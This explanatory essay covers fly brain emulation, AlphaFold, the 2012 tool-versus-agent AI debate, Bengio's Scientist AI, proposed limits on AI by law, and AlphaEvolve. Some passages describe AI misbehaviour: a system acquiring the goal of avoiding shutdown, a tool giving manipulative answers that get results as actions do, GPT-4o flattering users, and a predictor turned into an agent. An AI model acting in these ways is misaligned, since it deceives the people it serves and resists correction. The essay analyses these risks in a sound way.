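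The worm experiment is only a partial parallel, because its translating network learned to produce the walk, whereas Eon says its engineers set the links between known neurons and ready-made movements by hand. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts. A fairer test would replace the connectome with a randomly wired network and check whether the fly behaves any worse. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, told The Transmitter that Eon had published too little for anyone to know. Shiu conceded that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and suggested calling it an embodied model.

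The word "emulation" has a stricter meaning in the field. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey that Shiu co-wrote, defines a *simulation* as a model that matches a system's outputs by any means, and an *emulation* as one that produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on a person's diary could imitate the author's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the author's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The survey's minimum standard for an emulation includes modelling different types of neuron. Shiu's model arguably falls short of this, because its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

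### Flies that play video games

Later in 2026, researchers led by Janelia, working with Google and the University of Cambridge, released MaleCNS, a connectome of an adult male fly. It covers the brain and ventral nerve cord, with about 166,700 neurons and 125 million synapses. The journal *Cell* published the accompanying paper on 3 September, and within days programmers had connected simulations based on the map to video games.

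Alex Wormuth, a software engineer in Oklahoma, connected the map to the shooting game Doom. Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) describes how his program turns each frame into signals for 3,335 neurons that detect brightness and 811 that detect colour, then converts the network's activity into turning, moving and firing. When the player gets hurt, the program stimulates two neurons that release dopamine, in the hope of teaching the network to avoid damage. After thousands of rounds, the player still could not survive. Wormuth said in Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) that the fly had killed an enemy, but that he didn't think it had learned that this was how to beat the game. Another programmer, Jessica Paquette, connected the map to Super Mario 64, and her video shows Mario repeatedly jumping into a wall. GPT Astra wrote all of her code,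 according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist who writes about NeuroAI, examined the code he could find for other simulated flies that seemed to do much better. He concluded that most of these demonstrations did not show a fly's brain turning what it sensed into action. One simulated fly played Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. Its maker acknowledged that it had trained heavily on one song and could not play others, so it had mostly learned a fixed sequence and made little use of what it saw.

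Some of the other projects train a flexible program to turn the simulated neurons' activity into button presses. Because over 166,000 neurons respond to the game in different ways, the program can learn which combinations tend to accompany good moves. A randomly wired network might work nearly as well, just as untrained convolutional networks provided enough varied features for researchers to predict brain activity. Other projects use backpropagation to adjust the strengths of the connections inside the connectome, which produces an ordinary artificial neural network with a fly's layout. Mineault considers the connectome irrelevant in both kinds of project. He calls a complete loop from the senses to movement in an intact connectome a "research-grade problem".

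### What the map leaves out

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how much current each synapse passes. Shiu's model treats any two connections with 20 synapses as equally strong, though in the fly one might have far more effect than the other. The map also omits how easily each neuron fires and how long its signals take to arrive. Whether a connection excites or inhibits is partly a guess too, because glutamate can do either in flies. When Shiu and colleagues treated it as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the rate of false alarms in the proboscis screen rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

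Neurons also communicate by means other than ordinary synapses. Some release chemicals that spread more widely and change how whole circuits respond, which is partly why a hungry fly reacts differently to sugar from one that has just eaten. The model wrongly predicted that flies could feed normally without a type of neuron called Usnea. When the researchers blocked a gene that neurons need to make signalling molecules called neuropeptides, the effect on feeding was the same as silencing Usnea. This suggests that Usnea probably works through these molecules, which would not show up in a count of its synapses. The model also leaves out electrical connections between neurons, because researchers cannot identify them in the microscope images.

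The map also shows only the connections that the animal had when it died, not the rules by which experience would have changed them. Andregg acknowledges that Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories. Wormuth had to add his own learning rule, and Playground.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* reports that an earlier version of his fly failed tests of simple conditioning.

Researchers can fill some of these gaps by training the model. In a model of the fly's visual system, they kept the wiring fixed and adjusted the unknown quantities until the network could detect motion. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the network then accurately predicted which neurons in living flies respond to different sights. Training also helped the Beat Saber fly, but researchers checked the visual model against real neurons as well as on its task. The modellers still left out electrical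 synapses, chemical modulation and the brain's non-neuronal cells, as they explained on the website Machine Learning for Science (2024).

The fly is also an unusually favourable case. Its wiring differs little between individuals, and Mineault notes that this wiring determines what its circuits do more than learning does. Learning plays a much larger part in a mammal's cortex, so a model of the cortex without the right connection strengths would presumably lose more accuracy.

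### From a fly to a mouse

A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, a mouse's about 70 million and a human's about 86 billion. The summary page *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives these estimates for the two mammals:

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Largest piece mapped down to its synapses | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain |
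| Image data for a whole brain | about 0.5 billion gigabytes | 1,000 to 1,400 billion gigabytes |
| Memory to run a simulation | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes |
| Calculations per second | 5 to 10 million billion | about 10 billion billion |

Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Correcting a mouse's connectome by hand at the rate achieved for FlyWire would take over 16,000 person-years. These cost estimates are probably too low for current methods, since mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. But new methods could greatly reduce the cost. One attaches a molecular barcode to each neuron, so that software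 can match up its broken pieces without human help.

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, which covered the March announcement, reported that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Wissner-Gross has a point if he means computing power, because a mouse simulation needs only a few terabytes of memory, and researchers have already run crude simulations close to the size of a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that data is the more fundamental limit. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of the worm's neurons, and they are too slow to catch every signal. To set an emulation's connection strengths and check its behaviour, researchers would ideally record an animal's brain activity and then map the same brain, but very few such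 datasets exist. A mouse's wiring is also almost entirely unmapped, so two years looks far too short for a faithful copy.

### Copying without understanding

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, made the case for this route in a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. They argued that engineers could reproduce a brain's intelligence without designing it or understanding how the brain thinks. They would need a sufficiently accurate and detailed record of the brain's parts, and sufficiently accurate local rules for how each part affects its neighbours. Preserving Hope compares this to software that lets a laptop run games written for an old Nintendo console. The programmer has to reproduce how the console's chips work, but doesn't need to know anything about the games.

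The weakness in the aeroplane argument is that there may be no theory of intelligence comparable to aerodynamics. Copying a brain doesn't require such a theory, and the brain itself proves that the design works. Shiu's model gives this approach some support because it reproduced parts of the feeding and grooming circuits, although nobody had programmed either behaviour.

But whoever copies a brain still needs to understand its parts. Engineers wrote specifications for a console's chips, but nobody has one for a neuron. Researchers disagree about whether an emulation must include individual molecules, the brain's non-neuronal cells or the rest of the body. When a copy doesn't behave like the original, they also need some understanding of the circuit to find what is missing, as Shiu's team did with Usnea.

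The stronger objection to brain emulation as a route to AI is that engineers have already got much further by other means. Artificial systems solve research-level mathematics problems, while the best copy of an adult brain, a fruit fly's, predicts how the fly reacts to sugar. Even a virtual fly can be controlled without copying a fly's brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks, flies and steers by sight using an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies. Emulation also depends on engineered AI to trace neurons in microscope images, and further advances in AI may eventually make a mouse connectome affordable.

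Emulating a human brain may still be possible and worthwhile. A faithful emulation would let researchers test treatments for brain diseases and run experiments they could never perform on a patient. Some supporters hope that a machine built like a human brain would be easier to align with human values. Andregg similarly argues that an uploaded human could keep up with AI while retaining their memories and moral intuitions.

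Yet an emulated human could also help start an intelligence explosion. A programmer could copy a finished emulation as easily as any other file, and run it faster than a living brain if the hardware allowed. Suppose a company emulated one skilled AI researcher and ran 100 copies at ten times normal speed. Together they would do 1,000 years of thinking each year. If they used that time to design better AI or make emulation cheaper, the company could afford more copies or faster ones, and the cycle that Good described could begin even if no copy was cleverer than the original researcher.

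Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that those 100 fast copies would require about 10,000 billion billion calculations per second, a thousand times as many as one copy at normal speed. The copies would also have to wait for chip factories and laboratory experiments, which would not run faster. Even a fly's brain is still slow to simulate on ordinary hardware. Shiu's team needed about five minutes on a single processor thread to simulate one second of its response to sugar.

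## Route planners and protein-structure predictors: tools that answer but do not act

A route planner works out the fastest way to the airport but leaves the driving to someone else. Some researchers would like powerful AI to work the same way, so that machines only give answers and people decide what to do with them. One of the most useful tools of this kind is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two of its makers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. It is less clear whether a system that could answer questions on any subject would be safe if it only gave answers, or whether people would be content to keep it that way.

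### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids from a gene is easy, but measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the shapes of around 100,000 different proteins were known, compared with billions of known sequences.

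AlphaFold gets much of its information from evolution. Suppose the 12th amino acid of a human protein carries a positive charge and the 47th a negative one, and in the trout's version both charges are reversed. If the two sit side by side in the folded protein, reversing only one charge would make them repel each other and might ruin the protein, so natural selection would tend to remove that change. *Starting at Go* explains that amino acids in contact therefore tend to change together, even when far apart along the chain. A program that finds many such pairs can infer which parts of the chain touch.

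The version of AlphaFold that Jumper and colleagues described works in four steps:

1. Ordinary search software looks for related sequences and lines them up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. It also fetches the known shapes of similar proteins, if there are any.
2. A neural network works on this table alongside a second one, which has an entry for every pair of amino acids. In each of 48 stages, it uses each table to revise the other, partly by means of attention, the calculation behind language models. It also compares the pairs in threes, because any three points in space must form a triangle. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.)
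3. The last part of the network turns the pair table into positions. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at one point, and shifts and turns them into a shape. The pieces can come loose from the chain on the way, so one region can move without dragging the rest along.
4. The program feeds the result back into the network and repeats the process a few times.

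The network outputs a position for every atom except hydrogen, with a score from 0 to 100 for how much to trust each part. It takes about a minute on one graphics processor for a protein of 384 amino acids, not counting the search for related sequences. Its accuracy drops sharply when that search finds fewer than about 30 sequences.

In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP14, the 14th round of a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry's was 2.8 ångströms. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the contest, called the result "an astonishing breakthrough" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021).

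AlphaFold contributed a little to its own improvement. DeepMind's researchers had a first version predict the shapes of about 350,000 proteins that nobody had measured, and kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores. They then trained the same design again from scratch, drawing three-quarters of the examples from these predictions and the rest from measured shapes. The second version was considerably more accurate. As with AlphaZero, the improvement was limited to the task, because predicting protein shapes more accurately does not help anyone design a better neural network.

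### Copying neither the brain nor the molecule

AlphaFold owes almost nothing to studies of human thought. People cannot look at a list of amino acids and see the folded shape, so there was no human skill to imitate. AlphaFold does use attention, and one of its training exercises, filling in hidden entries in a table of protein sequences, comes from language models. But the parts engineers designed specifically for it reflect how proteins evolve and how points in space relate to one another.

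In nature, the chain folds into its final shape. For decades, researchers tried to imitate this by simulating the forces between atoms. According to *Starting at Go*, they gradually realised that physics alone would not give atomic accuracy without a revolutionary advance in computing, and by about 2010 they had begun turning to statistics from evolution. AlphaFold predicts the final shape without following the steps by which the chain folds. It therefore fits the aeroplane argument well, since it gets nature's result by a different process.

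The record on Sutton's Bitter Lesson is more mixed. Jumper and colleagues say the geometry they built into their network let it learn efficiently from a limited number of measured shapes. But its successor, described by Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, has less of this built-in knowledge. It has 4 stages for processing related sequences, down from 48, and no longer uses the rigid pieces. AlphaFold 3 starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step, much as image generators do with pixels. This let it predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs.

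### What AlphaFold still gets wrong

Many proteins change shape as they work, but AlphaFold usually predicts only one of their shapes. Abramson and colleagues give the example of cereblon, which is open on its own and closes around certain drugs. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape whether or not a drug was present. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* reports the same fault in predictions of adenylate kinase, an enzyme whose open state is essential to its function.

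Other proteins have long stretches with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 3 sometimes wrongly predicts an orderly structure for them. Abramson and colleagues reduced these errors, but did not eliminate them, by training the model on an earlier version's predictions, which showed such stretches as loose loops. *The Disordome Paradigm* cites a preprint in which AlphaFold 3 predicted order where there was none, or failed to predict it where it existed, for between a fifth and a third of the amino acids in disordered proteins.

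AlphaFold 3 may also depend more on familiar patterns than on chemistry. *Beyond rigid docking* describes an experiment in which Masters and colleagues altered the site where a drug attaches to a protein, for instance by removing the parts that held the drug or by crowding the space. The program still placed the drug in nearly the same position, although a chemist would expect at least some of these changes to dislodge it.

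Several groups have built similar programs, including Chai-1, Boltz-2 and Protenix. *A curated benchmark for cofolding models on kinase conformational states* notes that such models succeed much less often on molecules unlike those they trained on. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that shares DeepMind's owner, announced a system that it said more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of this kind. This is the company's own claim, but it suggests that specialist predictors can overcome some of AlphaFold 3's limits.

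These are ordinary errors, and researchers can catch them by measuring a protein before relying on a prediction. AlphaFold cannot order the chemicals or run the trial. The case for keeping powerful AI as a tool depends on how much of this safety would remain in a system that knew about much more than proteins.

### Karnofsky's argument from Google Maps

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In a passage that a forum user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he complained that the institute assumed such AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

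Karnofsky wrote out the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then shows the user that action, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries it out. If three routes to the airport take 42, 35 and 38 minutes, a route planner and a self-driving taxi would both choose the 35-minute route, but only the taxi would then drive it.

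Karnofsky argued that in nearly all modern software, the calculation is a separate step, so programmers can choose what the software does with the result. IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its best guesses with a score for each. He expected that general-purpose AI could be built the same way, though he was not highly confident that intelligence can always be separated into these steps. Such a system could make mistakes, but he saw no reason for it to trick anyone, because neither step includes an instruction to bring anything about.

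He also considered the objection that an AI would have to improve itself and would become an agent in the process. He replied that self-improving programs had led to few, if any, intelligence explosions so far, and that people could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and have a better tool at the end.

Keeping an AI system as a tool that answers but does not act would not rule out an intelligence explosion. If a tool displayed a better design for itself and engineers built it, the new tool might display an even better one. People would have a chance to inspect each design and stop before building the next, but this would help them keep control of the process only if they used that chance.

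### When an answer is also an action

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied later in 2012. He denied that most software works by making suggestions. A computer moves data around in its memory without the user's approval, and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's. People notice the programs that wait for their approval, but these are a small part of all software.

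He also thought that Karnofsky's first step hid most of the difficulty. A route planner can search a map by a standard method because the roads are already there. Nobody can list every possible plan for curing a disease, so a general planner would have to invent plans, which might require original research. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check a solution by turning the cube, but researchers took about thirty years to prove that some positions need 20 moves and to write a program that never needs more. A tool that could outdo them would presumably have to write its own programs. Even if it did all this before displaying an answer, it would be doing far more than the word "calculate" suggests.

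People might also be unable to check a tool's answer. If someone asked Deep Blue to justify a move, the full explanation would be a tree of billions of positions. Yudkowsky imagined a tool that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, when nobody can confirm that the protein will fold as the tool predicts. Biologists can now compare that prediction with AlphaFold's, but then they have to trust AlphaFold as well. Laboratory experiments are still the better check, but they are slow.

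His most important objection is that an answer can affect the person who reads it. Designers who want comprehensible answers might score the tool on whether people believe its accurate predictions. One of his readers imagined a patient asking for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is near and certain. If the patient despairs and dies, the prediction was accurate, the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. A system that can predict how people will react to its answers may thus identify some that get results as actions do.

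This last objection applies to a general-purpose system used as a tool, because a good adviser on medicine or politics has to predict what people will do. It does not affect AlphaFold, which has no information about biologists and gets no reward for their reactions. Yudkowsky acknowledged that no particular failure was certain, and Karnofsky could reply that designers should not score a tool on its readers' reactions. But language-model developers have done something close to such scoring by training models on which answers people prefer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively, and said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Flattery is much less harmful than a deadly prophecy, but it shows how a system that only answers can learn to influence its reader.

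### What a human check costs

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will choose agents even if tools are safer. His first reason is economic. Someone who asks for directions wants to get to the destination, and an investor would rather have the profit than excellent advice on what to buy in the next few microseconds. A tool leaves a person to do the rest of the work, and as the machine gets faster, that person accounts for a growing share of the delay.

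Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s, gives the limit. If a share *p* of the time goes to the part of a job that a machine can speed up, and the machine does that part *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Suppose a decision takes two minutes, one for the computer and one for the person who checks it, so *p* is 0.5. A computer ten times as fast speeds up the whole decision by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. An infinitely fast computer speeds it up by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, because the person still takes a minute.

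| Share of time that goes to human checking | Computer 10 times faster | Computer infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The same limit would apply to an intelligence explosion driven by tools. If human work took half the time in each round of improvement, instant answers from the AI could at most double the pace. To go faster, people would have to shorten their own part or give it up.

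People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess where each player works with a computer, human judgement once helped a great deal in choosing between the moves that different programs suggested. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human players now mostly prepare openings.

The law assumes that checking takes as long as it did before, but people can shorten it. An operator might review one decision in twenty, or only those above a certain cost, and let the machine carry out the rest. This would save time while keeping some human review, but it would also make the tool partly an agent.

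Gwern's economic argument applies to single-task tools when actions are quick and frequent. It implies that route planning will lead to self-driving cars, and trading advice to automatic trading. The argument is weaker for AlphaFold. If predicting a protein's shape had taken one year of a ten-year drug project, an instant prediction would make the project only 1.11 times as fast. Most of the remaining time would go to experiments and clinical trials, and turning AlphaFold into an agent would not make patients respond to a drug any sooner.

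### Learning by choosing

Gwern's second reason is that choosing actions makes a system better at learning. Suppose a chemist wants to find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a protein unravels. Each test shows only whether the protein unravels at one temperature. If the chemist fixes the tests in advance, they need about 100, one for each degree, but if they choose each test after seeing the last result, they can start at 50, discard half the range, keep testing the middle of what remains, and finish after seven tests.

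Gwern finds the same advantage at many levels of AI. Attention lets a network choose which parts of its input to work on, and other methods let programs choose their training examples or the design of a network. A robot that tries out its own grasps will learn more than one given a list of random arm movements, nearly all of which miss the object. He also argues more generally that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, since an agent can always choose only to answer.

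As Gwern says, that argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. Even if it does, the argument concerns only performance, and a hospital might reasonably accept slightly worse performance from a system that cannot alter prescriptions.

Many of Gwern's examples also involve choices that stay inside the computer. AlphaFold's use of attention, for example, gives it no power over anything outside the program. Karnofsky's definition even lets a tool collect data in a few simple, safe ways and recommend other ways to the user. Gwern's second claim is therefore most damaging where the useful information comes from acting on the world. Even a single-task protein predictor would probably learn more if it ordered its own laboratory measurements than AlphaFold did from whatever shapes biologists had published. The advantage should be larger for a general-purpose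 system, which has more kinds of action to learn from.

### From chatbots to agents

For a time, both sides of the 2012 dispute could claim some success. The chatbots of 2023 were far more general than most software, but they mainly answered questions, much as Karnofsky had expected. He was also right that acting can be separated from answering, but that separation makes acting easy to add. Turning a chatbot into an agent took little more than a separate program that reads the model's text, runs any command it finds there, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A commenter on the repost of Karnofsky's argument had warned that people could turn a tool into an agent relatively easily.

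Developers soon added the ability to act. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser to fill in forms and order goods. In February Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, Claude Code asks for permission first, but the programmer can switch these requests off. In practice, this setting lets the programmer choose between a tool and an agent. An impatient user might switch the requests off because, by Amdahl's law, time spent waiting for approval limits how much the software can speed up the work. GPT-6 Astra can also work as an agent.

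Specialist predictors remain in use, but they have lost some standing at the company that made the best-known one. Moon (2026), in *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, reported in July that DeepMind had disbanded the AlphaFold team as it focused on Gemini, its general-purpose model. The technology and its free database remain available, as KultureGeek's *Google DeepMind démantèle l’équipe AlphaFold pour accélérer sur Gemini* explains, so Moon's headline goes too far. Several researchers moved to Gemini-based projects in genomics, enzyme design and nuclear fusion, and others moved to Isomorphic Labs. Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president of research at DeepMind, acknowledged that the company's strategy had "evolved" towards more general models that can help in several sciences.

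A less gloomy explanation for the break-up is that AlphaFold had largely accomplished the task its makers built it for, and researchers elsewhere were already carrying the work forward, as Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. The database holds over 214 million predicted structures, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*, which used DeepMind's free server to run AlphaFold 3. Biologists can keep consulting these predictions without a team at DeepMind to improve them.

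Gwern's prediction that agents would displace tools has therefore come true much more clearly for general-purpose systems than for specialist ones. The AlphaFold researchers' move to Gemini was a shift from narrow systems to broad ones, rather than from tools to agents. A broad system can still be a tool, and some researchers now want to build one that remains a tool.

### Scientist AI

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and his co-authors proposed Scientist AI, a powerful system that would be trained to explain what it observes and would not act. They argued that training AI to imitate and please people is dangerous because it may acquire goals of its own, such as avoiding being switched off. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the idea.

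Scientist AI has two parts. One proposes theories that could explain the data and estimates how likely each is. The other answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by those estimates. Suppose someone asks whether a new chemical is dangerous. One theory, with a probability of 90 per cent, implies a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, while a rival, with a probability of 10 per cent, implies a 60 per cent chance. The overall risk is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60, or 6.9 per cent, whereas using only the most likely theory would give 1 per cent.

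Bengio and his co-authors hope to use such a system for scientific research, including research on AI safety, and as a guard for agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the risk of harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the risk was too high. A limit of 5 per cent would stop an agent from releasing the chemical in the example. As a guard, Scientist AI does not have to compete with agents commercially, which partly answers Gwern's economic argument.

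The main objection is that a good enough predictor can serve as the core of an agent. A developer could ask Scientist AI what a very capable person would do next to make money, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. Gwern reports that this worry seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. Even if Bengio's design removed the system's own goals, users could still apply it to theirs, so people would need to control who could use it and which programs those users could connect to it.

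The guard also has to be right about unusual actions, on which it has the least evidence. If none of the theories it considers predicts a danger, combining them will not reveal that danger. Someone also has to define harm and choose the limit. A low limit would block many useful actions, so companies in a hurry would be tempted to raise it.

### Keeping AI to tools by law

Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, physicists who help lead the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, want governments to enforce the restraint. Aguirre argued in 2025 that AI differs from ordinary software because it learns to reach a goal without being told how. People cannot reliably predict what it will do, and they cannot tell why from its weights. He considers systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy the most dangerous. A system with only one or two of these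 is easier to control. AlphaFold, for example, is highly capable at its task but neither general nor autonomous.

Aguirre and Tegmark want governments to stop companies from building systems that combine all three properties, at least until someone can show how to control them, and to encourage powerful tools instead. Aguirre's proposals include legal limits on the computation used to train or run a model, and stricter liability for systems that come close to combining the three properties. The computation limits would hardly affect tools like AlphaFold. DeepMind trained the 2021 version in about eleven days on 128 AI-chip cores, a tiny amount of computation compared with what large language models use.

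Supporters of task-specific tools say that these could give society most of the benefits of AI, including new medicines and safer cars. Society would lose some of the convenience of one system that can do everything, although Drexler (2019) proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* that many task-focused services could together provide general capability.

The main objection is that the ban would have to hold everywhere. Gwern's economic argument applies to governments as well as companies, so a country that kept to tools might fear falling behind one that built agents. In 2012 Karnofsky considered a similar objection, that competing teams would build agents to gain power quickly. He replied that the remedy would then be security measures to stop them. Aguirre and Tegmark propose roughly this, but it requires inspectors to monitor large computing centres in rival countries. A shared fear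 of losing control might persuade governments to accept such monitoring, much as fear of nuclear war led to arms inspections.

The law would also be hard to write. A chatbot and an agent can run on the same model, so a regulator who examined only the model could not tell which one a company was selling. Computation is easier to measure, but a limit on it would have to fall over time, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. And a law that allowed tools might still let people use them to build better AI, as Google did with AlphaEvolve.

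## AlphaEvolve: a program that sped up the training of the model it runs on

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind program that rewrites other programs so that they score better on an automatic test. Its job is limited, because someone has to supply both the code and the test. But in 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve had found a faster way to do some of the arithmetic in training Gemini, the language model it runs on. AlphaZero and AlphaFold also learned from their own output, but they only became better at playing games and predicting protein structures. AlphaEvolve's results help build better AI, and Google has published enough figures to estimate roughly how much.

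### How the search works

To start a search, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, a user writes a working program, however crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes a test that runs the program and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a program from its database, adds a few others that scored well, and puts them all into a prompt with their scores.
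2. A language model reads the prompt and suggests changes, each consisting of a piece of existing code and its replacement.
3. AlphaEvolve makes the changes and tests the new program. Small, easy tests come first, and only programs that pass them go on to the expensive ones.
4. The new program enters the database with its score and may become the starting point for a later round.

Suppose the original program takes 10 seconds and the model suggests three versions. One crashes, one takes 12 seconds and one takes 9. Later rounds will mostly build on the 9-second version. The database also keeps some programs that work differently from the fastest one, since a search that only refined that program could miss a better approach.

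*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the variation and the test determining what survives. So if AlphaEvolve's search imitates anything in nature, it imitates evolution rather than the brain. Its mutations are far from random, though, because a language model trained on a great deal of code can predict which changes are likely to make sense. This greatly reduces the number of attempts needed compared with earlier evolutionary programs, which changed code by handwritten rules. DeepMind's previous system of this kind, FunSearch, used a smaller language model and needed millions of suggestions to improve 10 or 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can improve hundreds of lines with thousands of suggestions.

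The test also filters out the language model's mistakes, because a wrong suggestion usually gets a bad score. But AlphaEvolve can work only on problems with an automatic test. For example, it can measure how fast a piece of code runs, but not whether a drug works in patients.

### A much faster kernel and a slightly shorter training run

Training Gemini involves multiplying very large tables of numbers, called matrices. The program that does this on a chip is a *kernel*, a small program for one basic operation. A chip's fastest memory is too small for a whole matrix, so the kernel cuts the work into tiles. The tiles have to fit in that memory, but if they are too small, the chip wastes time fetching data. The best size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices, and Google's engineers had written rules for choosing it.

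AlphaEvolve searched for better rules and judged them by the kernel's running time on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The engineers collected matrix shapes from real use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them, and kept the other half to check that the new rules also worked on shapes it had not used. The rules affected only how the kernel divided the work, so they could not make its answers wrong.

With the new rules, the kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent. A kernel that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time. If that saving shortened the whole training run by 1 per cent, the kernel must have taken up only about 5 per cent of the original run. By Amdahl's law, even cutting the kernel's time to zero would have saved no more than about 5 per cent.

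The search also saved the engineers time. Novikov and colleagues say that it took days to do what had taken the engineers several months of dedicated work, although Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the engineers' work took "weeks".

Google reported three other improvements to its computing:

| What AlphaEvolve worked on | Result |
|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's total computing capacity |
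| A kernel that calculates attention, for one widely used model | 32% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in a future TPU | Removed some unnecessary bits |

The first of these shows what AlphaEvolve's output looks like. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if half its processors are idle. For each machine, AlphaEvolve's rule calculates the share of the free processors that a new job would use, *c*, and the share of the free memory, *m*. The machine's score is then

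$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free, so *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free, so *m* is only 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The job goes to the first machine, which has the higher score. On the second, it would have used half the free processors and left 36 gigabytes of memory that might have gone to waste. Google's engineers said they preferred this rule to a neural network partly because an engineer can read and check it.

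The circuit simplification was a smaller success than it sounds, because Google's other design software found it independently. Outside engineering, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, known since 1969, needed 49.

### Later results

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the program had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. One of its circuit designs, which the company called counterintuitive, was built directly into the next generation of chips. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months.

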